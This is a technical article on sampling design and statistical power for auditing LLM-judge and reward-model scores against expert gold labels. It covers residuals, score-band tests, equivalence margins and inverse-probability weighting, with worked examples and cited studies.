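# Sampling design and statistical power for gold-label audits of proxy scores

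## Proxy scores, gold labels and what an audit has to decide

A gold-label audit checks an automatic score against expert judgment. Many organisations now use software to grade the output of AI systems. Common tools are the LLM judge, a large language model that marks each answer against a rubric, and the reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Either can score every item at little cost, but the expert judgment it stands in for is slow and expensive, so experts can label only a few. In an audit, experts label a sample of the scored items, and the organisation compares their labels with the scores to find out whether, where and by how much they differ.

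Between March and August 2026, 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 exchanges with a chatbot that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from procedures. Two physicians reviewed each exchange, and an LLM judge then classified the same exchanges using the same four categories. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the physicians chose the same category 93.1% of the time.

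Physicians could read all the exchanges because there were only 1,285. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), clinicians needed about ten minutes to evaluate one AI-written summary of a patient's records, while the best LLM judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. At those rates, evaluating 100,000 items would take one clinician about 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work, while using the judge would cost about $5,000. So a team scores everything automatically and pays for expert labels on a few hundred items, which would take one expert a week or two.

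### The vocabulary

The *proxy score* is an inexpensive automatic score given to every item. It is meant to stand in for the *gold label*, which is an expert's judgment of the item. The experts who supply gold labels in an audit are the *auditors*. The *pool* is the full set of scored items from which the team draws its sample.

The *residual* is the gold label minus the proxy score, with both on the same scale. It is negative when the proxy over-rates an item. In the Mayo Clinic data, a correct answer is coded 1 and an incorrect one 0. The judge failed 50 answers that the physicians passed (residual +1) and passed 35 that the physicians failed (residual −1). The other 1,200 residuals are zero. The mean residual is 15/1,285, or about +0.012, so this judge was slightly strict on average. A *divergence* is a systematic departure of residuals from zero, over the whole pool or in some part of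 the score range.

Two measures of spread matter, and people often confuse them. The *standard deviation* describes single items: roughly, how far a typical residual lies from the average residual. The *standard error* describes the sample average: how far it would typically land from the true average if the team repeated the whole audit with fresh random samples. For a simple random sample of n items from a large pool,

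standard error = standard deviation / √n.

More labels reduce the standard error but don't change the standard deviation. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

An audit's *false alarm rate* is the probability that it reports a divergence when there is none. *Power* is the probability that it detects, rather than misses, a divergence of a stated size. Audits conventionally fix the false alarm rate at 5%, counting departures in either direction, and aim for 80% power. With a 5% false alarm rate, the team reports a divergence when the mean residual in its sample is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

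### A running example

Suppose a team has a pool of 100,000 answers with proxy scores from 0 to 1. Gold labels use the same scale. The team sorts the answers by proxy score and divides them into deciles of 10,000. Within every decile the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the proxy score is often far from the gold label on individual answers. These errors average out to zero in the nine lower deciles, but in the top decile the proxy over-rates answers by 0.20 on average, so answers scored at 0.86 would have an average gold label of about 0.66. The team can afford 300 gold labels.

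The mean residual over the whole pool is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.02. Averaging over the pool shrinks an error of one-fifth of the scale to one-fiftieth.

Suppose the team draws its 300 answers at random and tests the overall mean. The standard deviation over the whole pool is about 0.306, slightly above 0.3 because the shifted decile adds some spread. The standard error is 0.306/√300, or about 0.018. The true mean residual of −0.02 is therefore only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and the audit has a power of about 20%. Reaching 80% with this test would take roughly 1,800 labels.

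These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on how relevant a passage is to a query, and found over-rating substantially more common than under-rating for every model and dataset. The Mayo Clinic judge, however, leaned slightly toward under-rating. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted judge scores to reference labels on one chatbot's answers and then checked the fit on other chatbots. The fit held for three of them, but the mean residual was −0.31 for a fourth, which had been set up to be unhelpful. That case is deliberately extreme, and the reference labels came from a stronger model rather than from people, but it shows that a shift of a few tenths can happen.

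### Why the usual validation misses this

Most teams check their LLM judge against experts before relying on it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the routine, in which teams collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, compute an agreement metric and, if it clears some threshold, use the LLM's ratings alone from then on. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that researchers commonly use correlation for continuous scores and chance-corrected agreement for categories. Neither metric is designed to detect the fault in the running example.

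Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow some upward-sloping straight line, so subtracting 0.20 from every gold label does not change it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports average absolute error alongside correlation because a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate well with human graders and still give scores far from theirs.

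Two measurements can be highly correlated and still differ by large amounts. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people the readings correlated at 0.94, yet Bland and Altman expected most differences between the meters to fall between about −80 and +76 litres per minute, a range too wide for clinical use. The mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, so the disagreement was mostly scatter rather than bias. They recommended analysing the differences directly, as an audit does with residuals.

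In the running example, the shift affects a tenth of the pool, so it lowers the correlation only slightly. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the proxy scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The fault then lowers the correlation between proxy score and gold label from 0.61 to 0.55. With 300 labels, a correlation of that size has a standard error of about 0.04, and the team has no fault-free figure to compare it with.

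Computing the correlation within each decile does not reveal the fault either, because it is about 0.08 in every decile, faulty or sound. The correlation is low because scores vary little within a decile, and a constant shift within the decile does not change it. Bland and Altman found a smaller drop when they split their data by range, with correlations of 0.88 in the lower part and 0.90 in the upper part, against 0.94 overall.

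Correlation can also be high when the systematic difference between two sets of scores changes sign across the scale. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) started with two raters' scores that had a negligible systematic difference and a rank correlation of 0.93. When they altered the data so that the raters disagreed in one direction at low values and in the other at high values, the rank correlation was 0.94.

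Agreement rates have a simpler problem in that they average over the pool. If judge and experts agree on 90% of answers in nine deciles and on only 60% in the top one, the overall rate is 87%, which would alarm few teams. The rate also depends on how common good answers are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are correct. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time, even though it cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

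Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this. It divides the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, where chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed both the agreement rate and kappa for 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, an agreement rate of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap. With two labels used equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and Norman and colleagues exclude human ties from the agreement rate, which probably raises it. Still, the agreement rate overstates how well these judges discriminate. High repeatability does not show that a judge discriminates well either. Two of the judges gave nearly identical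 verdicts on repeated runs but markedly favored an answer because of its position in the pair.

Kappa is better than raw agreement, but it still summarizes the whole pool in one number. The Mayo Clinic judge had a high kappa of 0.85, yet it passed 35 of the 357 answers that physicians had judged incorrect, or about one in ten. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those 35 answers were, which kappa doesn't show. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and an LLM ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same task, a spread that an average would hide.

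How the team uses the scores also matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels over 5,000 prompts. When used to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, the judge achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would achieve. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

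Correlation and kappa don't show whether a proxy score is too high, or where, but they are still useful. A very low value is a good reason to distrust a proxy, and a high value means the proxy carries information that an audit can use.

### The gold label has its own errors

Gold labels are imperfect because experts disagree with each other, and a single expert may label the same item differently on another day. Bland and Altman noted that if the established method is the more variable one, even a perfect new method will not agree with it. In an audit, random labeling error increases the standard deviation of the residuals without shifting their mean, so the team needs more labels for the same power. The Mayo Clinic study reduced this error by having two physicians review each exchange and discuss their disagreements, with a third physician joining when necessary.

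A shared bias among the experts is worse, because no number of labels will reveal it. If every auditor scores confident prose too highly, and the proxy does too, the residuals will look fine. Agreement between the auditors and the proxy also doesn't show that they are rating what the team cares about. Kim's method takes human ratings as the standard, which Kim calls "a pragmatic choice rather than a settled fact". An audit measures how far a proxy's scores are from those of a particular group of experts applying a particular rubric. Whether the rubric captures, say, patient safety has to be argued on other grounds.

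### Four decisions

Designing an audit involves four choices, and the other three depend on which divergence the audit is looking for. In the running example, a random sample of 300 puts about 30 labels in the top decile. Their mean has a standard error of 0.3/√30, or 0.055, so a shift of −0.20 lies 3.7 standard errors from zero. A test of that decile alone would detect the shift about 95% of the time, compared with 20% for a test of the overall mean using all 300 labels. The team has to choose the top decile before it sees any labels, because searching all ten deciles for the worst one would give it ten chances of a false alarm.

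The team must also decide which items to label. It may make sense to oversample high-scoring answers, since people tend to act on those. The sample then no longer resembles the pool, so the analysis has to correct for the difference.

An expert who sees a proxy score of 0.86 next to an answer may move their own rating towards it, which shrinks the residuals without making the proxy any more accurate. At the Mayo Clinic, the two reviewers could not see each other's assessments, and they classified each exchange before the judge did, so its verdict could not influence them.

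The last decision is how many labels to collect. Kim complains that validation studies seldom justify their number. Bland and Altman advised deciding in advance how large a difference would cause trouble in practice, and choosing the sample size accordingly. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes sixteen times as many labels as detecting a shift of 0.20 with the same power.

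## Which kinds of divergence an audit can test for

A proxy score can go wrong in several ways, and a test that reliably detects one fault may be unable to detect another. Before a team picks its sample, it needs to write down the quantity it wants to measure and a *null hypothesis*, the statement it will reject if the labels provide strong enough evidence against it.

Let S be an item's proxy score, Y its gold label and R = Y − S its residual. E[ ] is an average over items, so Δ = E[R] is the mean residual of the whole pool. Parentheses after Δ restrict the average to one group of items. For example, Δ(high) is the mean residual in the high tail, defined here as the top decile of proxy scores.

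| Target | Quantity | Null hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mean residual | Δ = E[R] | Δ = 0 |
| Residual within score band b | Δ(b) = mean of R over items with S in b | Δ(b) = 0 |
| High tail against the rest | Γ = Δ(high) − Δ(rest) | Γ = 0 |
| Change between two models or periods | C = Δ(new) − Δ(old) | C = 0 |
| Reversed ranking, where the proxy puts system A above system B | G = A's mean gold label − B's mean gold label | G ≥ 0 |

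The **overall mean** is the right target when the team only reports averages. If a dashboard shows an average score of 0.74 and Δ is −0.02, the experts' average would be 0.72, and which answers caused the error doesn't matter. Real gaps can be much larger. The documentation of *CJE*, the software library that accompanies Landesberg and Narayan's paper, reports that GPT-4o mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0 when checked against physicians' majority verdict on a medical benchmark.

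**Score band.** A band matters when people treat its scores differently from others, for example by sending out answers scored above 0.8 without review. (Bands that the team samples separately are score strata.) Naming the band in advance gives the test more power. A team that doesn't know which band to test can test all ten deciles and use the Bonferroni correction to limit the extra false alarms. The correction divides the false alarm rate by the number of tests. In the running example, with 300 random labels, this means testing each decile at 0.5%, which lowers the power to detect the faulty one from 95% to about 80%.

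A single joint test, which adds up the squared deviations of all ten deciles, does worse. Its power is about 70%, and a positive result doesn't show which decile deviates. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (*Calibration*, 2019) advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a similar joint test for medical risk models, on similar grounds. They also object that its groups are artificial. That applies to deciles too, since a deviation confined to the top 2% of scores would look only a fifth as large when averaged over the top decile.

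**High tail against the rest.** Suppose the proxy over-rates every answer by 0.10. Then Δ and every Δ(b) equal −0.10, but the contrast Γ is zero, and the error does not affect a team that uses the scores only to pick the better answers. In the running example, Γ is −0.20, the same as Δ(high), because the proxy is right on average outside the high tail. A random sample of 300 detects this contrast about 93% of the time.

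**Change.** To detect a change between periods, the team has to test the difference between the periods' mean residuals. Suppose the mean residual is −0.03 in January's audit and −0.04 in June's, each with a standard error of 0.018. The difference is −0.01, with a standard error of about 0.025, which is practically no evidence of a change, even though June's mean is significantly different from zero and January's is not.

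It also matters what changed. If a new model writes the answers, the team needs gold labels for both the old answers and the new ones. If only the judge is new, and both judges score the same answers, the gold labels drop out:

(Y − S(new)) − (Y − S(old)) = S(old) − S(new).

The team can compute this for the whole pool without gold labels, but it needs them to find out which judge is closer to the experts.

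A difference in means can miss most of what changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight judges on proposals for machine-learning research. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, a shift that recalibration can largely correct. The newer Mistral-Small judge was also more lenient on average, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Recalibration cannot separate proposals that have the same score. For Gemma, the average gap between versions was too small to distinguish from zero, but the gap had opposite signs for weaker and stronger proposals.

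**Reversed ranking.** The gold-label gap between two systems is the proxy gap plus the difference in their mean residuals:

G = (A's mean proxy score − B's mean proxy score) + Δ(A) − Δ(B).

Suppose A averages 0.78 on the proxy and B averages 0.74. If the proxy over-rates A by 0.10 and B by 0.02, then G = 0.04 − 0.10 + 0.02 = −0.04, and B is actually better. If it over-rates both by 0.10, it still ranks them correctly. A reversal therefore requires a difference in mean residual larger than the proxy gap, which is more likely when the proxy scores are close. The test is one-sided because the proxy's ranking determines which direction counts as a reversal.

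The team also has to decide what "better" means. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) uses the win rate, or how often A would beat B on a random prompt. The win rate and the mean gap can give opposite rankings, because a system can win most prompts narrowly and lose the rest badly.

### Errors that cancel

The overall mean residual is an average of the band means, each weighted by its band's share of the pool. That makes it blind to errors that offset each other. Suppose the proxy over-rates the top decile by 0.20, as before, and also under-rates the bottom decile by 0.20. Then

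Δ = 0.1 × (−0.20) + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × (+0.20) = 0.

The null hypothesis Δ = 0 is now true, even though a fifth of the scores are off by a fifth of the scale on average. A test of the overall mean will report a divergence 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate, whether the team buys 300 labels or 30,000. Extra labels only narrow the estimate around zero. A test of the top decile works as well as before. The contrast between the high tail and the rest becomes slightly easier to detect, because the rest now averages +0.022 and Γ grows in magnitude to −0.222.

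Van Calster and colleagues expect this pattern from any overfitted risk model, meaning one that has learned random noise in its development data. Such a model's predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Ordinary random error in a proxy can also produce the pattern, because the answers with the highest scores include a disproportionate number that scored too high by chance.

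Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. *Mean calibration* compares the average prediction with the average outcome, which corresponds to the overall mean residual. *Weak calibration* also requires predictions to be neither too extreme nor too moderate. *Moderate calibration* requires the right average outcome at every level of predicted risk, which is the score-band target applied to the whole range. *Strong calibration* requires this for every combination of patient characteristics, and they call it utopian.

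The usual check for weak calibration is a slope, which should ideally be 1. For continuous scores, the team can find it by fitting a straight line that predicts gold labels from proxy scores. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* explains, for medical risks, that when the average prediction is nearly right, a slope below 1 means that low predictions are too low and high ones too high.

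If the scores in the cancelling example are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the slope is about 0.73, and an audit of 300 random labels would detect the departure from 1 about 94% of the time. With the original fault, where only the top decile is wrong, the slope is about 0.86 and the power falls to roughly 43%. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that a good average and a good slope don't guarantee accurate predictions throughout the range, so a team worried about one band should test that band.

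### Putting the proxy score into gold units

Subtracting S from Y makes sense only if both are in the same units. A reward model may output 3.7 on an unbounded scale, and a judge may mark out of ten. Dividing the judge's marks by ten gives them the right range, but experts might still give an average of 0.5 to the answers the judge marks seven.

Two models given the same instructions may still not score in the same units. In their main experiment, Landesberg and Narayan gave the cheap judge and the reference model the same prompt and the same 0 to 100 scale. They then computed 95% confidence intervals from the raw judge scores. These intervals should contain the true average in 95% of repetitions, but they missed it in all 50.

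The team needs a map f from each proxy score S to the average gold label Y that experts would give at that score. The residual is then Y − f(S). Landesberg and Narayan use *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting map that never decreases as the score rises. For example, four answers might have judge scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8 and gold labels of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The label drops from 0.6 to 0.4 as the score rises from 5 to 6, so the procedure replaces both labels with their average, 0.5. The fitted values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the residuals are 0, +0.1, −0.1 and 0.

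These residuals always sum to zero because isotonic regression preserves the mean of the labels it is fitted to. A test of the mean residual on those same labels therefore passes however bad the proxy is. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about risk models, whose average prediction automatically matches the event rate on their own development data.

Holding back some labels from the same pool only partly solves the problem. A map fitted to half of a random sample will be right on average for the other half, apart from sampling error, because it already corrects for any bias in the pool. In the running example, the map would convert 0.86 to about 0.66, and most of the fault would disappear from the residuals. This repair is useful, but it doesn't test the scores people have been relying on.

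The team should therefore choose the map f before it draws the audit sample. If people read the scores at face value, f(S) = S. Otherwise the team can fit f to earlier labels, then collect new labels to check f on the model, period or band being audited.

A fitted map has its own sampling error, and the test has to allow for it. Suppose a team fits the map on 200 labels and tests it on 200 others from a source where nothing has changed. The map's average error is roughly as large as the sampling error in the test. If the team treats the map as exact, it would raise a false alarm about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

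### The Causal Judge Evaluation audit

The audit by Landesberg and Narayan puts most of this into practice. They took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and kept 4,961 after removing cases with incomplete data. Five *policies* answered each prompt, a policy being a model together with its instructions:

- a base policy, which was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt
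- a clone of the base policy that differed only in its random seed
- the same model with an unusual prompt about choosing between parallel universes
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- a deliberately unhelpful policy, with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1 nano supplied the proxy scores. The gold labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, and not from people.

Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on the base policy's answers, then tested the mean residual separately for each of the other four policies. With four tests, the Bonferroni correction gives each one a significance level of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The clone, the unusual prompt and the larger model passed, and the unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31. Of the five targets, this procedure tests for change between models. The map has already removed the base policy's average error, so a non-zero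 mean residual for another policy means that its average error differs from the base policy's.

The failure did not change the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan give the unhelpful policy a "corrected value" of about 0.48, against roughly 0.75 for the others. This is consistent with the ranking only if 0.48 is the estimate before correction, because a corrected value of 0.48 would imply an original estimate of 0.79, which would have put the policy first. On that reading, the policy's true average is nearer 0.17, and the judge badly understated the gap between it and the others.

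This result shows that the test can catch a gross failure, but −0.31 is easy to catch. If single residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the running example, about ten labels would usually be enough, far fewer than the 50 to 200 per policy that the paper recommends. The result therefore provides little evidence about sensitivity to smaller faults. The use of GPT-5 is also a limitation, since the judge came from the same company and the two models may share biases. The CJE documentation openly describes the experiment as "a model-reference study, not human validation".

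A second experiment used a more objective gold label: whether code passes its tests. GPT-4o mini judged code from five policies, with the map fitted on answers from GPT-4o. A deliberately buggy policy failed the audit at −0.280, and so did GPT-4o mini's own code, at −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the second failure to GPT-4o mini judging its own work.

That may be right, but the design can't establish it. GPT-4o mini also wrote worse code than GPT-4o, passing 80.9% of the time against 87.4%. That 6.5-point drop is exactly the size of the residual, so after mapping, the judge rated the two models about equally. This could happen if the judge favours its own code or if it misses the extra bugs. A second judge from another model family would help separate the two explanations.

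Landesberg and Narayan concede that a test of the mean doesn't rule out errors in subgroups or in the tails of the score distribution. They suggest checking residuals by decile when a team needs finer guarantees. The fault in the running example is one that a test of the mean can miss. A policy with that fault has a mean residual of −0.02, and an audit with 200 labels at the 0.0125 level would pass it more than 90% of the time.

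### Failing to find a divergence and showing that it is small

Landesberg and Narayan infer from the three passes that the mapped scores are unbiased for those policies, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that. With 100 labels and a standard deviation of 0.3, an ordinary test at 5% would pass a policy with a true mean residual of −0.05 about 60% of the time. The audit in the current CJE software, however, can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. When the software compares two policies and the interval for their difference includes zero, it warns that this is "not evidence that they are equal".

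To show that a divergence is small, the team has to swap the hypotheses. It first chooses an *equivalence margin* δ, the largest divergence that it is willing to treat as negligible. The null hypothesis is now that the divergence is at least that large, and the audit tries to reject it:

null hypothesis: |Δ| ≥ δ; alternative: |Δ| < δ.

The standard procedure is *two one-sided tests*. The first tests whether Δ is above −δ and the second whether it is below +δ, each at the 5% level. The team claims equivalence only if both succeed. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side, lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The same method works for a band, a tail contrast or a change, with that quantity in place of Δ.

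In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people rated 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality, and none of eight comparisons differed significantly from 3. A nonsignificant result alone isn't evidence of equality, so the study also ran equivalence tests with a margin of 0.30, chosen in advance, and all eight comparisons passed.

A difference can also be detectable and still negligible. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the 90% interval for the difference between two systems ran from +0.002 to +0.229 rating points. The interval excluded zero but lay within the equivalence margin of ±0.25, so the systems counted as equivalent. With a margin of ±0.20, the same data would have failed the equivalence test.

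This is why the team has to choose the margin before it sees any labels. If there is no agreed margin, the team can report the smallest divergence the data rule out. Zhang and Yang did this for one of their null results. They estimated an effect of 0.060 standard deviations and excluded effects of 0.143 or more, the upper end of the 90% interval. Readers can compare that figure with any margin they consider reasonable.

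The margin δ is best based on the decision that depends on the scores. If a shift of 0.05 would change which answers the team releases, δ has to be below 0.05. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead derives the margin from the variation between human annotators, on the grounds that people already tolerate that much. This avoids an arbitrary number, but the margin widens as the annotators disagree more, which makes it easier for a poor proxy to pass.

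Sometimes only one direction of divergence matters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a method for deciding whether an LLM can stand in for a human annotator. In its one-sided version, an LLM fails only if it lowers agreement among the annotators by more than the margin. The two-sided version also fails an LLM that raises agreement too much, because labels more uniform than human ones misrepresent the annotators. When only over-rating is a concern, an audit can likewise use a one-sided test to try to show that Δ is above −δ.

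An equivalence test on the wrong target can be worse than no test. In the running example, the proxy over-rates the top decile by 0.20, but its overall mean residual is within ±0.05, and an equivalence test of that mean with 300 random labels would pass about half the time. The same sample would include only about 30 answers from the top decile, giving a 90% interval about 0.18 wide for the mean residual there. That interval is too wide to fit within ±0.05, even if the proxy were accurate there on average.

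## Known selection probabilities and the weights that undo them

A team can send answers from the top decile to auditors more often than the rest. It could also favour medical answers or, as *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes, items on which the scoring model is uncertain. The analysis can correct for any such preference as long as the team knows each item's inclusion probability and keeps all of them above zero.

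### Weighting by inverse probability

If every item in a group has a 2% chance of selection, auditors see about one in fifty, so each item they see represents fifty. In general, an item with inclusion probability π gets a weight of 1/π.

Let x be whatever the team wants to average, such as the gold label, the residual, or a code of 1 for bad items and 0 for good ones. The pool has N items, and I(i) is 1 if the team sends item i to an auditor and 0 if it doesn't. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimate* of the pool average of x is

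estimate = (1/N) × sum over all items of I(i) × x(i) / π(i).

Items without labels have I(i) = 0, so the team never needs their x. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated draws of the sample. Since I(i) equals 1 with probability π(i), its average over repeated draws is π(i), and therefore

E[estimate] = (1/N) × sum of π(i) × x(i) / π(i) = (1/N) × sum of x(i),

which is the pool average. This argument assumes nothing about x, and it doesn't matter why the team favoured some items. It does require π(i) to be above zero. An item that can never be selected never enters the sum, and no weight can make up for that.

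In an example separate from the running one, a proxy flags 1,000 of 10,000 items as bad, and 800 of them really are. Another 450 bad items are among the 9,000 that it doesn't flag. Auditors label every flagged item and a random 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items in the pool | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 | 0.02 |
| Items labelled | 1,000 | 180 |
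| Bad items found | 800 | 9 |
| Weight | 1 | 50 |
| Estimated bad items in the pool | 800 | 450 |

An analyst who ignores the sampling design counts 809 bad items, 800 of them flagged, and reports that the proxy catches 98.9% of bad items. With weights, the nine unflagged bad items represent 450, so the estimated total is 1,250, of which the proxy catches 800, or 64%.

Ignoring the weights can even reverse the sign of a divergence. Code good items as 1 and bad ones as 0, for both the proxy and the gold label. The 200 good items that the proxy flagged have residuals of +1, and the bad items that it missed have residuals of −1. The unweighted mean residual is (200 − 9)/1,180, or +0.16, which makes the proxy look far too harsh. The weighted mean is (200 − 450)/10,000, or −0.025, so the proxy is slightly lenient if anything. (The standard error is about 0.014, so an audit of this size couldn't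 distinguish that from zero.)

The weighted figure of 64% is also uncertain, because it is based on nine items. One more bad item among the 180 would lower it to 61.5%, and a 95% interval extends from about 50% to nearly 80%. Large weights often make estimates noisier in this way.

The 64% figure is a ratio whose denominator is an estimated number of bad items. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that ratio estimates, unlike the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, need not be exactly unbiased in finite samples. In this example the ratio would be a little under one percentage point too high on average, which is negligible next to the sampling error.

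### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. The definitive examination may be expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly order it for patients whose test was positive. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the resulting *partial verification bias*. It inflates estimated sensitivity, the share of diseased patients who test positive, because most diseased patients who test negative never get the definitive examination. It also lowers estimated specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative.

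The errors can be very large. Pavlou and colleagues cite a heart-scan study in which correction reduced the estimated sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised the estimated specificity from 13% to 67%. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalysed data on a light-based test for breast cancer, for which only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. Inverse-probability weighting reduced the estimated sensitivity from 78.8% to 29.2% (95% interval 17.7% to 54.8%).

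In that reanalysis, Arifin and Yusof had to estimate the inclusion probabilities from the data. Their correction assumes that patients with the same test result were equally likely to get a biopsy whether or not they had cancer. This is doubtful if doctors also considered symptoms. Researchers who set the probabilities themselves don't need this assumption.

Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, set their own selection probabilities in a cervical screening programme in Andhra Pradesh, India. Each of 2,331 women had three tests: a Pap smear, a visual inspection and a DNA test for the human papillomavirus (HPV). The researchers referred every woman with a positive result for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix with a biopsy of any suspicious area. They also randomly assigned about 20% of the women to have colposcopy on the first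 day, whatever their test results.

Among women with a complete diagnosis, the HPV test detected 16 of 19 moderate or worse lesions, a sensitivity of 84.2%. Weighting reduced this to 61.2% and raised the specificity from 81.3% to 90.9%. The Pap smear's sensitivity fell from 63.2% to 46.5%. The order of the three tests did not change, but the programme would miss far more lesions than the unweighted figures suggest.

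The new HPV figure depends on three missed lesions, and Gravitt and colleagues suspect that two of them were diagnostic errors. The two women with these lesions tested negative for 37 types of HPV on two visits, so the virus had probably not caused the changes in their cells. Weighting magnifies such errors, because a wrong label on one item counts for all the items it represents. When the researchers counted only severe lesions and cancers, the HPV test detected all of them, with or without weights. In an audit, a second expert opinion would be sensible for any surprising label with a large weight.

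### Score-based correction

So far the weighted estimate uses gold labels and ignores the proxy scores of everything the auditors didn't see. In the running example that means ignoring 99,700 scores. *Score-based correction* starts with the average proxy score of the whole pool, then adds the weighted mean residual from the sample:

estimated average gold label = (1/N) × sum over all items of S(i) + (1/N) × sum over labelled items of R(i) / π(i).

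Machine-learning researchers have called this method *prediction-powered inference* since 2023. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that, when used to estimate an average, the method is algebraically identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976.

The team knows the average proxy score exactly, so all the sampling error comes from the residuals. For a simple random sample of n items,

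variance = (1 − n/N) × (variance of the residuals) / n.

The first factor is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the pool. For an estimate from gold labels alone, the variance of the gold labels replaces the variance of the residuals. If the scores in the running example are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the gold labels have a standard deviation of about 0.364 and the residuals 0.306. With 300 labels, the correction reduces the standard error from 0.021 to 0.018, the same reduction as adding about 125 labels. The gain is smaller if the team has already stratified the sample by score.

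With unequal probabilities and a separate random draw for each item, the variance becomes

variance = (1/N²) × sum over all items of R(i)² × (1 − π(i)) / π(i).

Items with large residuals and small inclusion probabilities contribute the most to the estimate's variance. Drawing each item separately also makes the number of labels random. A team that expects 300 could easily get 280 or 320, and if the proxy is biased, every extra label adds its residual to the sum and shifts the estimate. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) recommend a design that keeps the chosen probabilities but always selects the same number of items. In a simulation with a biased predictor, this design reduced the typical error by 30%.

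#### Why a poor proxy doesn't invalidate the estimate

The weighted mean residual is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average of Y − S. Adding the average of S cancels the S term and gives an estimate of the average of Y, for any S. If the judge breaks and scores every answer 1.0, for example, the average proxy score is 1, the weighted mean residual estimates the average gold label minus 1, and their sum still estimates the average gold label.

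The same holds if the team replaces S with a more elaborate prediction, such as one that also uses an answer's topic and length. Statisticians call this form *doubly robust* because it gives a valid estimate if either the prediction model or the inclusion probabilities are right. Both could be wrong in most observational studies, but in an audit, as Kim notes, the investigator sets the probabilities, so the estimate is valid even if the prediction model is wrong. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends the approach from averages to regression coefficients, again without assuming anything about the model's accuracy.

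A poor proxy reduces precision, and the basic correction can be less precise than using the gold labels alone. This happens when the slope of gold labels on proxy scores is below 0.5, because the residuals then vary more than the gold labels. The usual remedy is to multiply the proxy scores by a factor λ in both parts of the formula. For a simple random sample from a large pool, the best λ equals that slope, so a proxy unrelated to the gold label gets λ = 0 and has no effect on the estimate. In the running example, λ would be about 0.86 and would barely change the standard error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate remains unbiased for any λ chosen independently of the gold labels.

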